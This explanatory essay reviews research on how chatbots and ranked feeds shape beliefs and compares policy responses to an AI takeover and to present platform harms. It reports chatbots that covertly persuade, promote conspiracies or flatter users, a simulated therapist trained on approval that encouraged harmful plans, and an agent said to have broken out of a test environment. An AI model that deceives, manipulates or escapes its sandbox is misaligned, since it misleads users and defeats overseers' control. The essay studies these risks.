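In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told some chatbots to argue for the theory and others to argue against it. Both kinds changed people's minds substantially, and people rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. A company that chose between the two by user ratings would have picked the one that misled people.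 Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for *Who's in Charge?*, to find out how often something similar happens outside experiments. Two of them had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used software to look for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with plans that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for plans. Milder cases appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70.

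At a rate of one in 1,300, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 severe cases daily. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Ratings fell when users later regretted what they had done, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. They stayed high when users had acted on a false belief that the chatbot supported, presumably because these users hadn't found out that it was false.

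The potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say why. Their study was not an experiment, and it looked more at what might happen to users than at what did. People in distress may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them, and some would have reached the same beliefs without it.

### How large the effects are

Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people already differ. Suppose 100 people stand in a line from least to most conservative. An effect of 0.12 SD, which Gauthier and colleagues found for all their questions about policy and current events combined, would move someone from 50th place to about 55th. The fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 SD, would move someone about one place.

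Stray and colleagues' experiment probably underestimates what the alternative feeds could do, because it changed feeds only on desktop computers and people mostly use social media on their phones. They compare the result with the trend in the United States, where the gap in people's feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. By that comparison, the alternative feeds reversed about two and a half years of growing polarisation.

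Changing how a feed ranks posts also seems to have little effect on users' well-being. Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both looked for an effect and found none. Leaving a platform altogether improves well-being slightly. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election and compared them with people who did so for only one week. The study had 19,857 participants on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. On questions about how often they felt happy, anxious or depressed, the six-week group scored 0.060 SD better on Facebook and 0.041 SD better on Instagram.

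The improvement on Instagram was largest among women under 25, so an average can hide a larger effect on one group. An experiment can also miss a rare disaster. If a platform drove one user in 100,000 to suicide and didn't affect anyone else, an experiment with 20,000 people would almost certainly not detect it. Those deaths would be a strong reason to change the platform, but they wouldn't increase its average effect on humanity.

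For chatbots, the size of the effect depends on whether the user is discussing the topic with the chatbot at all. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems and people competed to change minds. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the people picked their own issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000. In another test, AI raised nearly three times as much for the charity Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising company did. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

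But researchers arranged these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment started. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with secret instructions. Whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

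Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert chatbot would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with plausible values ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

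The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who got at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations had more openings for such arguments weren't persuaded more.

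Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Pressure for engagement therefore discourages this kind of manipulation, because people dislike a chatbot that keeps disagreeing with them. Flattery increases engagement, so it is the likelier danger from a company that only wants more users.

The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't retrain the model to be persuasive, so a company that tried harder might persuade people more effectively. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and opinions on abortion or immigration would probably be harder to change. Because AI persuades people so well in studies, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that it is doing so on a large scale outside them, and found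 none.

An effect of 1 percentage point could still decide a close election. In a country with 100 million voters, that is a million votes, and if they all switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by two million. Elections can matter to humanity's future, so influence of this size could be an existential risk factor. But it is far smaller than the control over people's minds that Russell and Yuval Noah Harari describe.

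### Whether the effects last

Gauthier and colleagues found the best evidence of a lasting effect when they switched the ranking off. People who moved from X's ranked feed to the chronological one kept their opinions, probably because the ranked feed had introduced them to new accounts, which they followed and continued to see afterwards. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

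This may explain why the Meta experiments found so little. Switching off a ranking doesn't undo the choices people made under its influence. The comparison with a smoker's lungs is only partial, because anyone can unfollow an account. The explanation is also uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence, and the researchers couldn't measure traits such as a desire for control.

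A rough comparison of X users suggests that most of the change in opinion happens early. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, 25% of people new to it called the Trump investigations unacceptable, and 41% held what the researchers class as anti-Zelensky views. Among people who had used the ranked feed all along, the raw shares were similar, at 23% and 41%, though the two groups differed in age and education. If the feed moved people by another 0.12 SD every seven weeks, it would move them by about 0.9 SD in a year, and long-term users would have very different opinions from everyone else.

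Evidence from chatbots is similar. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants every week and found no sign that the effect of covert persuasion grew over time. Before the main experiment, they had asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly promoted it to some of them. Those people became 0.168 SD more positive about social media, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, about 60% of the original effect.

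That decline also helps adjust for a weakness in their main comparison. They measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but some of the covert messages were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the effect of the open conversation also fell by 40% in three weeks, it would be about 0.22 SD, still more than six times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint on conversations about issues such as housing and immigration, found that people became less confident in their views when a chatbot argued against those views, but not more confident when it agreed. The effects lasted up to 21 days. The lack of any strengthening is reassuring about political flattery, although Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's support does make people more confident that they are right in their own quarrels.

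People can also correct some of the damage. When Costello and colleagues told participants what was wrong with the chatbot's arguments for a conspiracy theory, the increase in belief disappeared. This worked because they knew whom the chatbot had misled and what it had said. Outside an experiment, someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot for months may never hear a correction, or may ask the same chatbot whether to believe it.

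None of these experiments tracked people for more than about six months. They show that an effect can outlast its cause by weeks, and perhaps by much longer when the effect is on which accounts people follow. No experiment on today's users could show directly that an effect is permanent, and so far nobody has found an effect that resists every serious attempt to reverse it.

### What trials on individuals can miss

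A feed can affect people who never use it. Journalists and politicians learn which posts do well and write more like them, and everyone else encounters the results in newspapers or parliament. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain, the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that only about 21% of American adults say they use X, but many journalists and political leaders do, so what happens there spreads into other media. Milli and colleagues likewise note that the Meta experiments couldn't measure how ranking changes what people post.

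A simple equation shows why an ordinary trial misses such effects. Suppose a person's level of polarisation is

$$Y_i = a + b\,T_i + s\,\bar{T}$$

$Y_i$ is the polarisation of person $i$, and $a$ is the level it would have without ranked feeds. $T_i$ is 1 if that person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and $\bar{T}$ is the share of the population that has one. $b$ is the effect of a person's own ranked feed, and $s$ is the effect of living in a society where everyone else has one too.

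A trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand people hardly alters $\bar{T}$. Both groups live in the same society, so $s\bar{T}$ cancels when researchers compare them, and the difference they find is $b$. If a government removed ranked feeds for everyone, polarisation would fall by $b + s$.

Suppose a trial finds that $b$ is 0.03 SD. If $s$ is 0.30, ranked feeds have raised polarisation by 0.33 SD, eleven times the trial's estimate. If $s$ is zero, the total effect is 0.03. If $s$ is −0.02, perhaps because journalists and voters react against the worst posts, the total is only 0.01. The trial would find 0.03 in all three cases. People who think feeds have done enormous damage can therefore say that trials don't refute their view, but they can't use a trial's failure to measure $s$ as evidence that $s$ is large.

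*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about $s$. The researchers built a small news site on which each visitor's behaviour changed what later visitors saw. Hundreds of participants each clicked on an article and could then highlight it, which is similar to liking or sharing. People with extreme views highlighted more often than moderates did.

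In the model behind the site, every click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 100, one person who clicks and highlights counts as much as 101 people who only click. The site can also personalise the ranking by ranking articles separately for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. The most active left-wing readers, who tend to be the most extreme, then determine what moderate left-wing readers see at the top of their list, and the same happens on the right. In the experiment, strong personalisation and a large bonus for highlights led people to choose more extreme and more polarised news than a neutral ranking did.

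A trial that randomly assigned individual readers to different rankings could miss this loop, because the loop depends on what other readers do. But the experiment measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe, and its participants saw short lists of news on an artificial site. The results support the idea that $s$ is above zero for news consumption, but they don't show how large it is on real platforms.

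Economists have found a different effect on people who don't use a platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because they might really have to act on their answers. In the 2023 working paper, they wanted an average of about $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. By the usual economic measure, both platforms were good for them.

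The researchers then asked students to suppose that others at their university would leave too. On average, students were now willing to pay about $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many active users would prefer the platform not to exist, but they stay because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. An ordinary trial that pays individuals to leave would measure the loneliness of leaving alone as well as any benefit, so it could make the platform look better than it is.

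This result is good evidence that people can use a product heavily without being glad it exists. It also shows how a harmful system could survive without anyone wanting it, as in Andrew Critch's story of the production web. But the students were estimating how they would feel in a situation they hadn't experienced, and they are a small and unusual part of humanity. The trap also isn't permanent, since people could leave together if somebody organised them.

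Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, measure its effect on whole student communities, including the effects students had on one another. When Facebook arrived at a college, students' mental health got worse by about 0.085 SD compared with colleges that didn't have it yet. This effect is larger than those Allcott and colleagues found, but only about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Most of the period came before Facebook introduced its News Feed, so the harm can't have come mainly from engagement ranking.

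National trends give another reason to doubt that $s$ is enormous. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for about four decades, much longer than ranked feeds have existed. Feeds may have made it worse, but something else must have started it. A stronger test, which only the platforms or a government could arrange, would give different rankings to whole cities or regions and then compare their residents, including those who don't use the platform.

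| Study | Participants and duration | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 44,000 on Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Switching ranking off didn't change political attitudes | Nearly everyone had used ranking for years |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, 7 weeks | Switching ranking on moved opinions by 0.12 SD, and switching it off didn't move them back | One platform in 2023, and users had chosen their original feed |
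| Milli and colleagues | 806 on Twitter, one survey | Ranking favoured angry political posts that users didn't prefer | Measured feelings immediately after each post |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, 10 days | Fewer hostile posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party | Short |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on three platforms, up to 6 months | Alternative feeds reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD | Changed desktop feeds only |
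| Allcott and colleagues | About 35,000 on Facebook and Instagram, 6 weeks | Leaving improved emotional state by 0.04 to 0.06 SD | Tested whole platforms, not ranking |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | College students, choices about 4 weeks | Many users would prefer the platform not to exist | Students imagined life without it |
| D'Ignazi and colleagues | Hundreds on an artificial news site | Rewarding engagement and personalising lists made news choices more extreme | Measured clicks, not beliefs |
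| Cheng and colleagues | 800 in live chats, one conversation | Flattery made people surer they were right and less willing to make up | Measured intentions, with no follow-up |
| Sharma and colleagues | About 1.5 million Claude conversations | Severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 | Not an experiment |
| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 Americans, one conversation | Chatbots could raise belief in conspiracies, and corrections reversed it | Researchers told the chatbots to mislead |
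| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 people, 18,978 conversations | AI persuaded better than human experts | Researchers arranged the conversations |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 voters, 8 weeks | Covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 point, one open conversation by 21 | One issue and restrained instructions |

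## What the reframing would change in policy

Outsiders can give whole cities different feeds only if the platform agrees or a law forces it to. A legislator who believes feeds are already doing existential damage should want such a law urgently. A legislator who expects a future AI to take over has more reason to regulate the few companies that could build it.

### If the danger is a future takeover

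People who expect a takeover want governments to check a model before its developer can lose control of it. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills of this kind, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in how much they demand:

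- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to do the testing and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would require a licence. No developer could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.
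- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

The SAFE AI Act fits the takeover scenario best, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. In Daniel Kokotajlo's first example, people lose the chance to prevent a takeover while the dangerous AI is still unreleased. The bill would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use its powers under the bill to ban fully automated AI research.

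None of the three is law. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. States have moved faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

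On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text:

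$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

$N$ is the number of words in a test text (strictly, words and word fragments), and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to word $i$ before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each one a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. A cap would forbid models with a perplexity below an agreed figure.

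Altman and Brockman don't propose a number for the limit. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is unfair to the principle, since a limit that loosens only when safeguards improve could still hold a company back, but nobody can enforce a limit without a number.

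Perplexity would also be a proxy objective, so a company at the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and train it harder to complete tasks. Salib and Goldstein feared that this kind of training might undo some of a model's human-like behaviour.

Companies ask for shared limits because slowing down alone puts them at a disadvantage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI says, as Constantin reports, that an agent broke out of a closed test environment in September and that the company then paused work on its strongest models, although this set it back against competitors. But a company that wants restraint in general can still prefer a weak law. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating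 to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

An American law wouldn't stop a developer in another country. Some researchers therefore propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips to detect violations.

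### If the damage is already under way

Someone who accepts claim (b), that the catastrophe has begun and people can still stop it, will care more about software that billions of people already use than about the next model. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating that software. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

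In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act on the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke it. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could be fined up to 6% of the worldwide revenue of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance met its reported 2025 target of $186 billion. In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion.

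A third case, in November, came closest to Stuart Russell's diagnosis because it concerned the ranking itself. The European Commission preliminarily found that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, quotes an official saying the investigation was "addressing a business model". Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but the Commission thought it hadn't analysed them properly or done enough about them. TikTok can still contest the findings, which also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds, as Isola (2026) notes in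 *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*.

American law makes this approach harder. A 1996 provision, Section 230, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, so lawyers have sued over the design of the platforms instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over her childhood addiction to their platforms. It awarded her $6 million, and Meta's share was $4.2 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, or roughly $4.2 million every 11 minutes. But the trial was a test case for thousands of similar claims, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost Meta $8.4 billion. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms.

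The Los Angeles verdict is consistent with the experiments that found small average effects, because the jury only had to decide whether the platforms had harmed one person.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first few weeks. The rule doesn't change how any feed ranks posts, so Australians can join the same feeds when they turn 16.

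New York and California have passed laws that target the ranking by restricting personalised feeds for people under 18 unless a parent consents. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, and in 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's. Both states also regulate companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine and must have a plan for users who talk about suicide, and in California they must remind children every three hours to take a break. These precautions are sensible, but neither chatbot law restricts training on users' approval, so a company could follow both and still build a chatbot like the simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned through such training to encourage harmful plans.

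Researchers also need access to the platforms' data to find out whether any of these rules work. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits and lets approved researchers request data about the risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for not giving researchers the access the Act requires.

### If many smaller harms add up

Kasirzadeh argues that governments regulate AI's social harms and its catastrophic risks under separate frameworks, and that dangers can build up unnoticed between them. Suppose a bank regulator sees more fraud with cloned voices, an energy regulator sees more attacks on the grid, and an election authority sees more fake videos. Each might reasonably judge its own problem manageable. Only someone who saw all three reports could tell that society was becoming less able to handle a crisis.

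Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of oversight. In the first, separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread from one bank to many. In the second, a central authority oversees the development of advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, because an AI takeover could spread too fast for a network of sector regulators to respond. The first tier still lacks thresholds for action, and without them its regulators may not know when to act on the reports they share.

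Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people still have. Governments could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and how large a part they play in courts, policymaking and security forces. Laws could require human approval for critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. A tax on AI revenue could pay for human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues would also strengthen people's influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that faithfully argue for a person's interests.

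They expect the limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the more reason people have to evade it. A company might assign one manager to approve 500 AI decisions a day. With less than a minute for each, the manager could meet a legal requirement for human approval but would have little influence over the decisions. A country that enforced such rules strictly could also fall behind its rivals.

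Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society more resilient to harm from AI. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Resilience would include hospitals that can keep treating patients when their computers fail. In the earlier invented example of a society that can survive shocks smaller than 10, a cap on AI would reduce the yearly damage, while resilience would speed up the repairs. Resilience helps regardless of what caused the damage, so governments can invest in it before anyone settles which AI is to blame.

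Resilience is less reassuring against a takeover. A hospital that can recover from ordinary hackers might not survive a superintelligence that keeps looking for remaining weaknesses. Resilience also takes years to build, and there may not be enough time if Paul Christiano is right about how soon people could lose control.

### If the market itself is misaligned

People who think that markets are already a misaligned superintelligence believe that rules for one product don't address the cause. They would instead change who owns companies, how companies compete or what the law says companies are for.

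The change in purpose has partly happened. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such companies must balance profit against a stated public benefit. But only shareholders can sue directors who neglect that benefit, and shareholders usually want profit. Different ownership would remove the pressure for profit, although a publicly owned laboratory could still pursue a narrow target, like the United Nations food programme in Daniel Schmachtenberger's example.

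These critics' arguments could lead to different policies on competition. Meredith Whittaker worries that a handful of corporations have too much power, which suggests breaking them up. In Andrew Critch's production web scenario, companies do harm because each would fall behind if it stopped, and more companies could make that worse. American regulators tried to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but a federal judge ruled against them in November 2025. If they had won, Instagram would have had a less powerful owner, but it would also have had to compete with Meta for people's attention.

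### Four measures under each diagnosis

The table compares how much four measures would help if each diagnosis were correct.

| Measure | A future AI takes over | Feeds and chatbots are doing the damage | Many AI harms accumulate | Markets are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on AI capability | A lot, if companies everywhere obey it | Little, since today's systems are capable enough to do harm | Some, because automation would slow down | Some, because it limits one race |
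| Ban on engagement-based ranking for minors | Almost none | Directly, but only for minors | A little | A little, because companies would find other proxies |
| Developer liability | Some, through lawsuits over early incidents | A lot where victims can prove the cause | Little where many systems share the blame | Some, because companies pay for harm they now pass on |
| Public audit access | A lot, because it shows whether companies obey a cap | A lot, because outsiders could measure the harm | A lot, because monitoring needs data | Some, though it leaves companies' goals alone |

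The capability cap would prevent more harm than the other three measures together if the takeover view is right. If that view is wrong, the cap could delay medical treatments and other benefits for little gain. The ban for minors would do little harm and be easy to repeal, but it would hardly affect the chance of a takeover. It might not help children much either. When researchers removed ranking from adults' Facebook feeds, the adults spent less time on the site but saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

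Liability works well for moderate harm but badly for existential harm, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $50 billion from a project that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, so society should want the company to drop the project. But even if a court would take everything the company owned, the company's expected loss would be only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and it would still profit on average. After human extinction, there would be no court to impose even that loss. Liability could still prevent a takeover indirectly if companies had to pay for smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another firm's computers, because that would give them a reason to fix the problem while they still could.

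Audit access is useful under every diagnosis. In September 2026, groups that campaign about children's use of social media and groups that campaign about human extinction signed the same letter asking US Senate leaders for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits of advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor the company chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news, so publishing the results would make these audits more valuable. Audits also depend on good tests, and the standard ones missed the simulated therapist's harmful advice.

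### Where the diagnoses conflict

The fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm is about attention. Legislators would face harder conflicts even if they paid equal attention to every danger.

The first of these is over time. The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took almost three years to reach the preliminary finding on "rabbit holes". That is slow, but people can recover from most of what a feed does in three years. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the chance of losing control of AI is 10% a year, roughly Christiano's estimate for the coming year, the chance of losing it during that wait is

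$$1 - 0.9^{1.5} \approx 15\%$$

Someone who thinks the annual chance is 0.1% gets about 0.15% from the same formula and might prefer to spend the 18 months writing better rules.

A law that fits one danger can also miss another. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties depend on how many people use a platform, so they would not apply to a laboratory that had built a superintelligence and released it to nobody. TikTok's feed would fall outside a law that covers only the most capable models. One regulator could enforce both kinds of law, but it would need experts in both child psychology and computer security, and its managers would have to choose which to hire first. Separate regulators would avoid that choice but recreate the gaps that worry Kasirzadeh.

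Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A government that bans a harmless ranking system can repeal the ban next year, but it won't get another chance if it fails to stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals. This difference favours strong rules on advanced AI even when a takeover is fairly unlikely. But a regulator with enough power to stop every dangerous project in the world could itself cause a permanent loss. A corrupt global authority with exclusive access to the best models would be well placed to create a dictatorship like the one in Hilary Greaves's "Secret lock-in". Kasirzadeh's central tier would therefore need courts and legislatures that could overrule it.

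### Whether regulation can show that people are still in control

If the Commission forces TikTok to change its feed, that should count against the claim that people have lost control of platforms, but how much depends on how far the change goes. Legislators can pass a law that nobody enforces. A company can pay a fine and keep its ranking algorithm, or remove infinite scroll and find another way to keep people watching. The strongest evidence would be a platform that changed what its ranking algorithm optimizes for, lost engagement as a result, and still hadn't restored the old system years later.

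Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people can no longer correct the platforms. They think a new law has a 90% chance of passing if people are still in control and an 80% chance if they aren't, since a powerless legislature can still pass laws. They think a lasting change that reduces the platform's engagement has a 50% chance if people are still in control and a 10% chance if they aren't. The table shows how each result would change the 10% estimate.

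| What happens | New probability that people have lost control |
|---|---|
| Legislators pass a law | 9% |
| A serious attempt produces a lasting, costly change | 2% |
| A serious attempt fails | 17% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why a fair test requires saying in advance what would count as success. Otherwise a believer can dismiss every reform as cosmetic, and a sceptic can treat every new law as proof that the system works. By this standard, the European cases provide little evidence so far, because the Commission's findings are preliminary. The American verdicts show that ordinary people can still make a very large company pay, but not that paying changes its ranking.

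Success in regulating feeds would be weaker evidence about advanced AI. Governments have had more than a decade to learn how feeds work, and no government thinks its country's security depends on TikTok's ranking. Many do think it depends on having the best AI, so they may be less willing to restrain the companies that build it. The Trump administration's treatment of advanced models is more relevant, if Hashim and colleagues are right that it already resembles a system of approval before release. A hard test would be whether a government could keep a leading model off the market for a year while a rival country released its own.
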